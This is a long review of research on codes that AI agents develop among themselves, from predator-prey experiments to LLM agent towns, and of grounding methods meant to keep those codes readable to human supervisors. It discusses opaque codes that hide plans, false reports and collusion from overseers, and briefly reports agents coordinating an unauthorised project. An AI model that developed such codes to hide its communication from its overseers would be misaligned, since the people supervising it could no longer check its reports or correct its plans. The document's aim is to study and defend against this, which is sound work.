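A predator agent can detect a false message from a teammate only if it can interpret the message. The same is true of people who supervise a team of agents by reading its messages. If the team uses an opaque code, which the agents can interpret but people cannot, supervisors cannot tell a true report from a false one or a harmless plan from a harmful one.

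The argument that agents will tend to develop such codes has three steps:

1. Agents that learn from how well they do a task have a reason to use a code that works, but no reason to use one that people can read.
2. Short messages are cheaper than long ones, so agents tend to leave out whatever their partners can do without, including much that an outsider would need.
3. People who supervise the agents by reading their messages then lose their evidence of what the agents are doing and why.

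Predator-prey experiments support part of this view, but their agents start with no language. Language models already use human language, so something has to cause them to depart from it.

### Why reward does not make a code readable

Jim and Giles's scoring formula gave no points for readable messages, and they could not explain the code that evolved. Counting the possible codes shows why an unreadable one is likely. Suppose a team has eight symbols, labelled N, NE, E and so on, and needs one for each of eight directions. There are 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 40,320 ways to match symbols to directions, and all of them work equally well for the hunt. Only one matches the labels, and nothing steers agents that start from random behaviour towards it.

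Reward does not favour unreadable codes either. Rawal and colleagues' blind predator followed two simple commands that the researchers could map. OpenAI's *Learning to communicate* describes agents that invented words for landmarks, which the researchers could translate as "top-most" or "left-most". When the researchers removed the agents' shared coordinate system, the agents referred to landmarks by colour instead. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'naturally' In Multi-agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) responded to several reports of this kind, but its own experiments with two agents in a reference game gave mostly negative results.

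The count does not apply to language models, which have learned from human text and would use N for north without further training. Their messages can still drift from human language if reward depends only on the task. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) recounts a well-known case from 2017, when Facebook researchers trained two agents to negotiate over a set of items. The agents were not rewarded for using grammatical English, and their messages turned into repetitive strings that scored well but read like nonsense. The researchers changed the training to keep the messages humanlike, but newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down an AI in a panic because it had invented a secret language.

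### Why messages get shorter

Predator-prey research offers less support for the second step, because designers usually fixed message length and the agents gained nothing by being brief. In Hu and Krishnamachari's experiment, however, predators on a crowded radio channel learned to send fewer messages. Brevity can also leave a supervisor with nothing to read. If predators use silence to mean that the prey is in the south, for example, the log is empty whenever the prey is there.

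Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each one takes time and computing power to generate. Suppose two agents often exchange a 30-token instruction, and need 60 tokens to agree on a two-token abbreviation. Each use then saves 28 tokens, so the total saved exceeds those 60 tokens by the third use. Agents that will work together only once have no reason to agree on an abbreviation.

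Pei, Huang and Wang (2026), in *When LLMs Develop Languages*, built a system that exploits this saving. They show a language model a few dozen questions with answers and ask it to invent a compact symbolic language for reasoning about them. Copies of the model then use the candidate languages on new questions. The system picks out answers that are correct and use few tokens, and gives them back to the model so that it can improve the languages, for instance by removing redundant notation. The best languages pass unchanged into the next round. When the system later answers a question, its aim is to

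maximise the probability of a correct answer, subject to *E*[*C*] ≤ *B*,

where *E*[*C*] is the expected number of tokens generated and *B* is a budget. Readability is not part of this objective. In their plain-language summary of *When LLMs Develop Languages*, the researchers describe languages that models can read "without caring about human readability".

The system generated three to six times fewer tokens than a model reasoning step by step in ordinary language, with no loss of accuracy. This count excludes the tokens needed to give the model each language's rules, which the researchers account for separately.

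The experiment shows that models can invent compact codes when people ask for them, but not that they would do so unasked. A person should also be able to follow much of the reasoning by using the written card that the system stores for each language, which lists its symbols, its grammar and the reasoning operation each symbol stands for. Some of the languages also stay fairly close to ordinary English.

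### What supervisors lose

An unreadable message board hides the predators' plans from researchers. But researchers can still watch every move on the grid, and they can replay a hunt with different messages to see what changes.

Language models that write software or run a project together do much of their work in text, so their messages may be the main record of who decided what and why. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026), a post by researchers this science funder supports, says that people who cannot read that record find it harder to notice collusion or cheating, work out how the team reached an answer, and trace its errors. The post also says they can no longer take over from an agent partway through a task.

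Keeping a complete log does not solve the problem. Satya Nitta, a co-founder of the AI company Emergence, told journalists that being able to observe agents is not the same as understanding them, a point SmarterArticles endorses.

### GlossoGen: an emergency by phone

The best evidence that language models can depart from English comes from *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), which presents a platform for experiments on how agents' languages change. In its main scenario, a cube-shaped alien called a Veyru falls ill on Earth. One agent plays a stranger who can see the alien but knows nothing about its anatomy, and the other plays a doctor who knows the medicine but cannot see the patient. The stranger must describe the symptoms and report how the alien responds to each treatment, while the doctor gives instructions. The alien gets worse if they take too long.

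The agents therefore need each other's information, much as predators do when only one of them can see the prey. They repeat the task over many rounds and can hold a "postmortem" between rounds to discuss what happened and agree on conventions. The platform also includes a "Spot the Differences" game, in which the agents' messages changed similarly.

*AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026), a report by the Indian news site ummid, describes AI agents that shortened an instruction from a full English sentence to "@D8fB" over several rounds. The agent that received the shortened instruction understood it and acted on it. Nobody had told the agents to encode their messages, and they had no need to hide them.

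Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that new languages emerged only with pressure to be efficient, a capable model, and the postmortem. People could not understand these languages, which were compositional and let the agents form new words from existing parts.

Such codes need efficiency pressure to emerge, which is good support for the second step of the argument. They also need a capable model, which suggests that they may become more common as models improve. The role of the postmortem is partly reassuring, because agents that agree on conventions in a discussion may leave definitions there that a supervisor can find.

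This only helps with the agents that had the discussion. New agents learned an existing language from seeing it in use, and weaker models that could not have invented one could still learn it, so a code could spread well beyond the team that defined it. But if a weaker model can learn a code by watching, a model that supervisors use to monitor the agents could probably learn it too.

### Codes that depend on context

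Even a supervisor with a complete dictionary may not be able to tell what a message refers to. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had two language-model agents build a code from meaningless symbols. The agents used it to communicate about eight objects that differed in colour, shape and size. In each of 200 rounds, both agents saw the same four objects, and the sender had to tell the receiver which one was the target. In one version, each message was three symbols long and used an alphabet of three symbols, so 27 messages were possible.

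Agents that could look back only at the last 20 rounds chose the correct object 66% of the time near the end, compared with 25% for guessing. On average, three quarters of the objects shared their usual message with at least one other object, but the receiver could often work out which one the sender meant because it had only four objects to choose from.

Suppose, for example, that the eight objects form four pairs, and both objects in a pair have the same message. When one of them is the target, the other is among the three remaining candidates with probability 3/7. When both are candidates, the receiver has to guess and is wrong half the time, so overall it is right with probability 1 − 3/14, or 79%. A supervisor who knows the whole code but cannot see the candidates is right only 50% of the time.

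Memory mattered more than the number of possible messages. The most reliable agents kept private notebooks and reached 87% with 25 messages to choose from. The researchers could read an agent's notebook, though its partner could not. In this experiment at least, an agent's notes were a better guide to what its messages meant than the messages themselves.

### Emergence's simulated towns

Unlike GlossoGen's agents, whose task rewarded speed, Emergence's agents had a much looser assignment, but some of them still became hard to follow. *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (Fernández de Lis, 2026) describes how the company set up eight simulated towns with the same rules and ten agents each. Seven of the towns each ran on a single language model, and the eighth used a mixture. The simulation lasted 16 days, and the agents could use more than 120 tools and read real news.

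In the first days, the share of messages that researchers could not understand rose to about 55% in the Gemini town, 50% in the GPT town and over 40% in the Claude town. It reached 20% for DeepSeek and stayed below 5% for Qwen and Mistral almost the whole time. The Grok town collapsed on the fourth day.

These percentages come from human reviewers' judgements, so they measure what particular readers could follow and not whether a message could be deciphered. A reviewer who has read the whole history of a town will understand more than one who starts in the middle. Emergence did work out some of the phrases later:

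| Phrase | Town | Meaning | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "clean null" | GPT | A verified absence of a signal, which itself counts as evidence | 863 |
| "name-first" | Claude | Taking responsibility for a claim by attaching one's name to it | 1,065 |
| "cold read" | Mixed | A check by someone with no stake in the outcome | 1,472 |

The most popular phrase, which agents used about 5,000 times, was "the ledger remembers", a warning that agents' actions go on record. SmarterArticles attributes it to agents running on Mistral, whose messages were among the easiest to read. Agents in a town can evidently invent a lot of jargon without making their conversation hard to follow.

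Pressure to be brief does not obviously explain the towns' language. One Claude agent praised "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time", which is longer than saying plainly that the paper had survived three independent reviews. The large differences between models under identical rules also suggest that much of the effect came from the models' own style. So the towns are better evidence that agents can become hard to follow than they are for the argument's explanation of why this happens.

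It is also unclear how much a supervisor would miss if half the messages were unreadable. Suppose agents discuss a harmful plan in five messages, and each has an independent 50% chance of being unreadable. The chance that the supervisor can read none of them is 0.5 to the power 5, or about 3%. But jargon tends to cluster around particular projects. If the five messages are either all readable or all unreadable, the supervisor misses the whole plan half the time. The risk therefore depends on which messages people cannot read, and an average over a town doesn't measure that.

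Mixing models may help a little. *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (Downes, 2026) summarises a report from Northeastern University in which agents used less slang when several models took part, though the slang term "cold read" still came from the mixed town.

### Conventions that people and models do not share

People also develop shorthand with regular partners, so a person who works closely with a model might pick up its conventions. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues tested this in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) using tangrams, which are ambiguous figures made of simple shapes. One partner describes a figure and the other tries to find it in a grid of ten. The partners swap roles each turn and see the correct answer after each one. Each figure comes up five times over 50 turns.

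| Pair | Correct at first | Correct at the end | Words per description at first | Words at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | between 20 and 58 | about 30 |

The two copies of GPT-5 started badly, so they must have learned from each other during the game. Their descriptions hardly got shorter, which fits GlossoGen's finding that agents need pressure to be efficient. People already have that pressure because talking takes effort.

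When pairs of people described the figures, 68% of their descriptions were comparisons such as "the ice skater", compared with 5% for pairs of GPT-5 copies. Most of the GPT-5 pairs' other descriptions were of geometric shapes or mixed the two styles.

Jones and colleagues then instructed GPT-5 to use short comparisons, as people do. About 59% of its partners took it for a human, no more than one would expect from guessing. Accuracy improved slightly but remained well below that of pairs of people. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same instructions did very well, and their messages were as short as people's.

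Unlike an opaque code, the words "leaping dancer" are readable to anyone, but the partners seem to disagree about which figure they describe. A supervisor could likewise read every word of a conversation between models and still misjudge what the models are referring to.

The experiment doesn't measure how often that would happen. The people were partners in the game, not supervisors, and some of the errors came from GPT-5 misunderstanding them. Tangrams are unusually ambiguous, and the researchers gave GPT-5, a 2025 model, little time to reason. They also mention an earlier study in which models trained to be successful and brief did form conventions with human listeners. It seems to matter a great deal whether a model develops its shorthand with people or only with other models.

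### The reply: much of this is abbreviated English

SmarterArticles argues that the messages in Emergence's towns are compressed English, not a cipher. The phrase "three cold hands" makes sense once the reader knows that a "cold read" is an independent check. Surgeons and air traffic controllers also speak in ways that confuse outsiders, and we don't usually conclude that they are hiding something.

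There is good theoretical reason to expect agents to develop shared jargon. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, cites two decades of work on the Naming Game, in which simple agents meet in pairs, propose names for something and learn from each encounter. The whole population can settle on one name without a leader or a plan. Baronchelli and colleagues later found that groups of people, and then groups of language models, also formed shared conventions through local encounters. Agents that meet repeatedly and remember what they said will naturally use shorthand instead of explaining everything again.

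Baronchelli also objects to the more dramatic headlines. The study does not show that the agents created a whole new language, or that they meant to keep people from understanding them. Emergence ran each town only once, so nobody knows how reliably the result would repeat. As of late September 2026, the company had not released the full transcripts, according to SmarterArticles, so outsiders could not check how much of the language they could recover.

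Language models often leave other clues to what their codes mean. Pei and colleagues' system keeps written definitions, Talebirad and colleagues' agents kept notes, and GlossoGen's agents discussed their conventions between rounds. Jim and Giles's predators left no such clues, and their code was a table of bits with no underlying English to recover.

The reply works well for the towns but less well for GlossoGen. Nobody could guess what "@D8fB" means just from knowing English, although someone who had read the earlier rounds might trace it back to the original sentence. Some phrases from the towns are also hard to explain. Emergence's researchers could not decipher "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted". SmarterArticles points out that demurrage is a charge for holding on to an asset and that "ghosted" is ordinary slang, but those definitions don't explain "valve".

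Some of these messages may have no definite meaning, as Baronchelli notes that a few used technical jargon with no clear referent. Agents can repeat an impressive phrase without anyone acting on it, just as Lowe and colleagues' agents sent signals that made almost no difference to their partners. Replacing such phrases with others while the town is running would show whether the original phrases affected the agents' behavior.

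The argument about oversight does not depend on agents intending to hide anything. A supervisor who has to approve an action within minutes gains little from a translation that takes a week, even if the agents were willing to explain themselves. Baronchelli notes that shorthand has also helped agents coordinate an unauthorised project outside such experiments, though it did not cause the project.

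### Unreadable, undeciphered and concealed

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the claims that a message is unreadable, undeciphered, or deliberately concealed. A message is unreadable if a person cannot understand it on sight. It is undeciphered if people have studied it with the available context and still don't know what it means. It is deliberately concealed if the agents chose its form to keep someone from understanding it.

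| Example | Unreadable on sight? | Deciphered? | Evidence of concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jim and Giles's message strings | Yes | No | None; nothing in the scoring favoured it |
| "Cold read" in the mixed town | Yes, in the town's sense | Yes | None |
| "Mouthless action-change" in the towns | Yes | No | None |
| GlossoGen's languages | Yes | At least partly, since the researchers identified their structure | None; the agents had no need to hide |
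| Pei and colleagues' symbolic languages | Some of them | Yes, with the written card | None; the researchers asked for brevity |

Supervisors may only need a glossary to understand an unreadable message. For an undeciphered one, they would need experiments, or training that ties messages to observations or human words from the start. If agents are concealing their plans, a glossary may not help for long, because the agents can change the code once people have learned it.

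None of these studies reports the comparison needed to show concealment. Researchers could give the same team the same task twice and tell the agents in only one run that people are reading their messages and will block certain plans. If messages about those plans became harder to read only in that run, while other messages did not, that would be fairly strong evidence of concealment, because ordinary compression should affect harmless messages just as much.

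In the closest predator-prey result, from Vanneste and colleagues, the predators did not learn to hide the meaning of their messages from prey that overheard them. This offers little reassurance about language models, which were trained on a great deal of text about secret codes and may already be able to predict well what an eavesdropper would understand.

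## The view that codes can be kept readable

If thousands of codes would serve a hunt equally well, a team gives up nothing by using one that people can read. Reward alone won't lead agents to a readable code, but designers can add a second training objective that does. This approach, called grounding, ties messages to observations or to human words so that people can check what the messages mean.

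Grounding may even help agents hunt, because they often fail to develop a code on their own, and partly fixing the code in advance removes much of that difficulty. Grounded teams have mostly done at least as well as teams that learned their messages from reward alone, but there is less evidence that people can read the grounded teams' messages.

### Messages that describe what the sender sees

Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, trained each agent to send a compressed description of its own view. An autoencoder is a network that squeezes its input into a short code and then tries to rebuild the input from that code. The method has four steps:

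1. The agent's vision network turns what it sees into a list of 128 numbers, φ.
2. An encoder compresses φ into a short string of symbols (ten bits in one task), which the agent broadcasts.
3. A decoder produces a reconstruction φ′ from the string, and training reduces the squared error ‖φ − φ′‖².
4. The other agents learn from reward how to respond to the strings.

One of the three test tasks resembles a search for stationary prey, though none was a hunt. In it, three agents with limited views all had to reach a goal on a 15×15 grid. They took 103.5 steps with autoencoder messages, 169.0 without messages and 184.8 with messages learned by trial and error. Trial-and-error agents with Eccles and colleagues' added biases towards signalling and listening still took 158.0 steps.

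Lin and colleagues then let reward also shape the messages, which had simply described what the agents saw. Performance fell in two tasks and stayed about the same in the third.

To find out what the messages meant, the researchers grouped similar ones and looked at what the agents saw when they sent them. In a game where two agents had to open a red door before a blue one, they sent one group of messages when the red door was open and another when neither agent could see a door. A person could compile a dictionary this way, but might need a separate one for each agent, because each trains its own autoencoder and can use different symbols for the same thing. The decoder rebuilds the network's 128 numbers rather than a picture, so it doesn't help a human reader much either.

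### Messages that resemble those of teammates

*Learning to Ground Decentralized Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* deals with the problem of separate dictionaries. It treats all the messages in one hunt as partial views of the same events, and trains agents to make them more like each other than like messages from other hunts. For message *i*, the training penalty is the average over the other messages *p* from the same hunt of

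−log [exp(*m*ᵢ · *m*ₚ / τ) / Σ exp(*m*ᵢ · *m*ₐ / τ)],

where the sum runs over all other messages in the batch, the dot product measures similarity and τ is 0.1. Suppose there is one other message from the same hunt and one from a different hunt. If their similarities to message *i* are 0.9 and 0.5, the penalty is about 0.02. If both are 0.7, it is 0.69.

This penalty alone would not produce useful messages. Predators that repeated one message throughout a hunt and another throughout the next would incur very little penalty while telling each other nothing about the prey, so the ordinary reward has to prevent this.

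In the predator-prey test, four predators had to surround each of two prey completely, but they could see only a short distance and could not see one another. They gained 10 points for a capture and lost 0.5 for a failed attempt. Over six training runs, the contrastive team learned faster and ended with a higher reward than teams that used autoencoder messages, DIAL or no messages.

Its messages also formed fewer and more clearly separated groups than the autoencoder team's, which is evidence of a consistent code. But the researchers did not match the groups to events or ask anyone to read them, and they left improving interpretability to future work.

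A consistent code should be easier for newcomers to use. *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (2023) tested this by mixing predators from different training runs. Predators trained with contrastive learning scored −17.2 with contrastive partners they had not trained with and −28.5 with autoencoder partners. The paper calls its results with unfamiliar partners "far from optimal".

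### A vocabulary of six words

Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave predators six English words to use in the hunt, "Prey", "North", "South", "East", "West" and "Center". A rule-based program, which they call an oracle, converts what a predator sees into the correct description, such as "Prey North".

During training, each predator learns to produce the oracle's description one word at a time. The penalty for each word is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the predator gave to the correct word, so it is about 0.1 at 90% and 2.3 at 10%. Under a second objective, predators learn to understand descriptions by matching them with the observations they describe. They learn to hunt at the same time, using the same internal layers for hunting and language.

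In the main hunt, four predators had to find and catch two wandering prey on an 18×18 grid. Each predator knew its own position and saw the five-by-five block around it. The team lost a point for every step. Toquebiau and colleagues compared their system, LAMARL, with silent predators and with three kinds of team that sent short lists of numbers. The first kind learned its messages from reward alone, the second also grounded them with an autoencoder, and the third trained them to resemble representations of the oracle's sentences.

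The scores are learning curves over seven runs. LAMARL finished highest in this hunt, in a continuous hunt with two predators and one prey, and in three other tasks. Silent agents did worst overall. LAMARL's messages averaged 1.19 words, so readability did not require long messages.

Further tests on the 18×18 hunt show where the gain came from:

- Predators that wrote their own messages did about as well as predators whose messages came from the oracle, so they had learned the language properly.
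- Predators that learned to describe what they saw but never sent a message beat ordinary silent predators. Some of LAMARL's advantage therefore came from the describing exercise and not from communication.
- Predators that sent their raw observations did worse than every team that sent words. The raw observations contained more information, but the predators found them harder to learn from.

The researchers also wrote their own messages. They put trained predators in an empty grid, announced a prey in one direction and recorded how much more often the predators moved that way. If a predator goes north 20% of the time without a message and 30% of the time after "Prey North", the change is 0.3/0.2 − 1, or +50%. The predators generally moved in the announced direction, though the effect was less clear in some cases, such as "Prey West", because these predators already tended to go west. The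 researchers chose the messages, as in the tests of causal influence, so this is good evidence that the predators act on the words as a person would expect. However, the test covers only single moves in an empty grid, not captures.

LAMARL predators also coped best with unfamiliar teammates. When the researchers built teams from up to four separate training runs, LAMARL's success rate fell moderately but stayed the highest. Success rates fell more for the teams that sent numbers, including the team whose numbers were trained to be closer to sentences.

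### Sentences borrowed from a language model

Writing an oracle takes a programmer who knows what is worth saying. Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024), in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, took their examples from a language model instead. Their system, LangGround, works as follows:

1. Three GPT-4 agents play the hunt through a text interface and send each other messages in English. The researchers store each message with what its sender saw and did.
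2. An embedding model turns each message into a list of 256 numbers, with similar sentences getting similar lists.
3. New predators, built much like IC3Net's, learn to hunt and to send lists of 256 numbers. When a predator is in a situation that appears in the stored examples, training adds a penalty of λ(1 − cos(*c*, *c*ₕ)), where *c* is its message and *c*ₕ is GPT-4's. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The weight λ sets how much the wording counts against the reward.
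4. To read a message, a person looks up the stored sentence with the most similar list.

LangGround predators searching for a stationary prey on a 5×5 grid did about as well as an autoencoder team. They matched IC3Net when they could see adjacent squares and beat it when they could see only their own. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's example messages helped because they reflect competent play, so imitating them also guided the predators' moves. The gain may therefore have come partly from the search skill reflected in those messages.

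*Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines all three ideas. Its system, GLC, compresses messages with an autoencoder, aligns them with GPT-4's sentences, and makes teammates' messages similar when they are sent within five steps of each other. The table shows the results. On the large grid, ten predators that could see only their own square had 60 steps to find four prey.

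| Team | Bits per message | Steps, 5×5, sees adjacent squares | Steps, 5×5, sees own square only | Success rate, 20×20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0 | 6.6 | 19.8 | 15% |
| IC3Net | 8,192 | 5.5 | 15.0 | 35% |
| Autoencoder | 24 | 5.4 | 10.6 | 58% |
| LangGround | 8,192 | 5.3 | 10.8 | 40% |
| GLC | 32 | 4.5 | 8.7 | 72% |

Alignment with English made GLC faster on the small grid. When Du and colleagues removed the alignment and kept the rest of the system, the predators took 10.9 steps instead of 9.1. But English alone doesn't explain the results on the large grid, where LangGround did worse than the autoencoder, whose messages have no connection to words.

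Both groups measured readability by comparing the looked-up sentence with what GPT-4 had written in the same situation. They used BLEU, which scores from 0 to 1 how many words and phrases two texts share. GLC scored 0.65 with alignment and 0.04 without it. The comparison with LangGround is less reliable. Its LangGround figures match those that Li and colleagues published, except that the figures for the two versions of the small hunt are swapped. Li and colleagues had also reported these figures as gains over ungrounded messages rather than as absolute scores.

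Such scores can also miss an error in the prey's location, which would send a predator relying on the translation to the wrong square. Li and colleagues tested predators on prey locations not seen in training. When the prey was at (1,1), their example message translates as a report of prey at (1,0). The average cosine for that location was 0.81, the same as for another location where the example was correct.

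### Preparing agents for strangers

A team can also make its code easier to learn by teaching it to newcomers. Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, used a game with three possible observations and five symbols. A teacher and a student see the three observations in turn, and the teacher sends a symbol with each. The teacher then sees one of the observations again, but the student does not. The teacher sends another symbol, which the student must use to identify the observation.

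Partners that always train together can ignore the lesson and memorise a fixed code. There are 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 ways to give the observations different symbols, so two agents that trained separately are unlikely to have memorised the same code. When Cope and Schoots paired such agents, the students were right 39% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing.

Channel randomisation makes a memorised code useless during training. One version, channel permutation, shuffles the symbols at the start of each game and keeps the same mapping until the game ends. If the teacher's symbol 2 arrives as 5 during the lesson, it also arrives as 5 in the test, so the student can succeed only by learning from the lesson. The other, message mutation, gives each symbol some chance of changing at random, and the teacher has to keep track of what the student received.

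Students then understood unfamiliar teachers 96% of the time with permutation and 98% of the time with a mutation rate of 30%. Permutation made training slower and harder to stabilise. Mutation required the designers to mark which part of the game was the lesson. When every symbol changed, accuracy with unfamiliar teachers fell to 49%, apparently because teachers no longer learned to create a clear code.

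A person who watched the lesson could also learn such a code, even though its symbols have no connection to words. Such lessons would be difficult for predators spread across a grid because they usually don't see the same things, as the teacher and student do during the lesson. A lesson at the start of every hunt would also take time.

### True messages that leave things out

A message can be readable and accurate and still omit what a supervisor needs. LAMARL's six words describe where the prey is, but a predator can't use them to say "I'll take the left side" or "I'm about to strike", so two teams with different plans could leave identical logs. The omission matters most when every predator already sees the prey and has little to report except its plans.

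The words are also coarse. "Center", the four directions and combinations such as "North East" make nine places. If they divide the 18×18 grid evenly, each covers 36 squares. Naming one of nine places takes about 3.2 bits, while naming an exact square would take 8.3. The coarseness evidently did little harm in this hunt, since the words beat raw observations, but it might do more when predators must fill four particular squares at once. Designers also have to choose new words for each task, and the predators cannot add any that the designers missed.

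LangGround has the opposite problem, because its messages can carry far more than their translations convey. If a message has a cosine of 0.82 with a sentence, about a third of its squared length (1 − 0.82²) lies in directions unrelated to that sentence. Teammates receive this part and could learn to use it, but the translation discards it. The look-up also returns one of GPT-4's sentences even when none fits.

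Translations are least reliable in situations that nobody thought to include in the examples, and these may well be the ones a supervisor most needs to understand. On a 10×10 grid, Li and colleagues provided example sentences for only some of the situations and tested messages in the others. The average cosine was 0.67 when three quarters of the situations had examples, and 0.30 when half did. For GLC, it fell from 0.71 to 0.43.

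### Whether the words keep their meaning

Continued training for reward could make messages drift from their original wording. In LangGround's hunt, the weight λ on wording is 1, so training reinforces a change that lowers the cosine by 0.1 if it improves the reward part of the objective by more than 0.1. Li and colleagues found that predators failed to align their messages with English when reward was weighted too heavily, and that too much weight on wording kept them from learning the task. GLC's blind predators took 9.6 steps with an alignment weight of 0.5 and 10.2 with a weight of 1. Giving readability a high weight can therefore hurt performance, though in GLC the effect was small.

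None of these studies reports what happens when language training stops but training for reward continues, which is the relevant case for agents that keep learning after deployment. GlossoGen's agents started with fluent English and still moved away from it under pressure to be quick, so starting with a readable language is probably not enough to keep a code readable.

An oracle like LAMARL's offers a partial safeguard. Because it can describe whatever a predator sees, a program could compare each message with the oracle's description and flag any that differ. This would catch both drifting meanings and false reports, which grounding alone does not prevent. Lin and colleagues warn that their method assumes all agents are cooperating. The check works only where the supervisor has access to the agents' observations and the messages describe only those observations, so it could not verify a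 message about what a predator intends to do.

### Putting a person in the team

The most convincing test of readability would be to replace a trained predator with a person who receives only the translated messages, and see whether the team still catches the prey. *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016) describes an early test of this kind outside hunting. A sender learned both to label images and to tell a partner which of two images was the target. People then took the partner's place and tried to pick the target from the sender's word.

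Li and colleagues came closest to this in a hunt where a GPT-4 agent stood in for the person. The agent had not trained with its two teammates and exchanged English messages with them through the translation system. The table shows the average number of steps on the 5×5 grid, where hunts stopped after 20 steps.

| Team of three | Sees adjacent squares | Sees own square only |
|---|---|---|
| Three LangGround predators | 4.3 | 10.9 |
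| Three GPT-4 agents | 6.8 | 11.6 |
| Two LangGround predators and GPT-4 | 8.5 | 15.5 |
| Two autoencoder predators and GPT-4 | 10.3 | 17.5 |
| Two silent predators and GPT-4 | 10.6 | 20.0 |

With blind predators, the silent mixed team never finished in time and the LangGround mixed team often did, so messages of some kind helped. Readable messages may not have been necessary, because the autoencoder team also did better than the silent one. Each average covers only 24 hunts, and the two-step difference between LangGround and the autoencoder could easily be chance. With this much variation, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size would require about 90 hunts per team. Both mixed teams that used messages were also much slower than teams that shared a code from the start.

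A test with people should show each person no more than a predator would see, and compare how fast they reach the prey with true messages, with messages from other hunts, and with no messages. If people are about as fast as a trained teammate only when they get the true messages, the words contain the information that teammate needs. People should also send messages in their own words. LAMARL's predators have a vocabulary of only six words, but work in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) trains agents on messages written by a language model so that they can understand ordinary English.

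A team could hunt successfully with a person even if the agents' messages contain information that the words leave out. To check for this, researchers could translate every message into English, turn the English back into numbers and deliver those numbers instead of the originals. If the team then hunts worse, the translation left out something useful. LAMARL largely avoids this problem because its predators send only words, and they hunt about as well when the oracle chooses the words.
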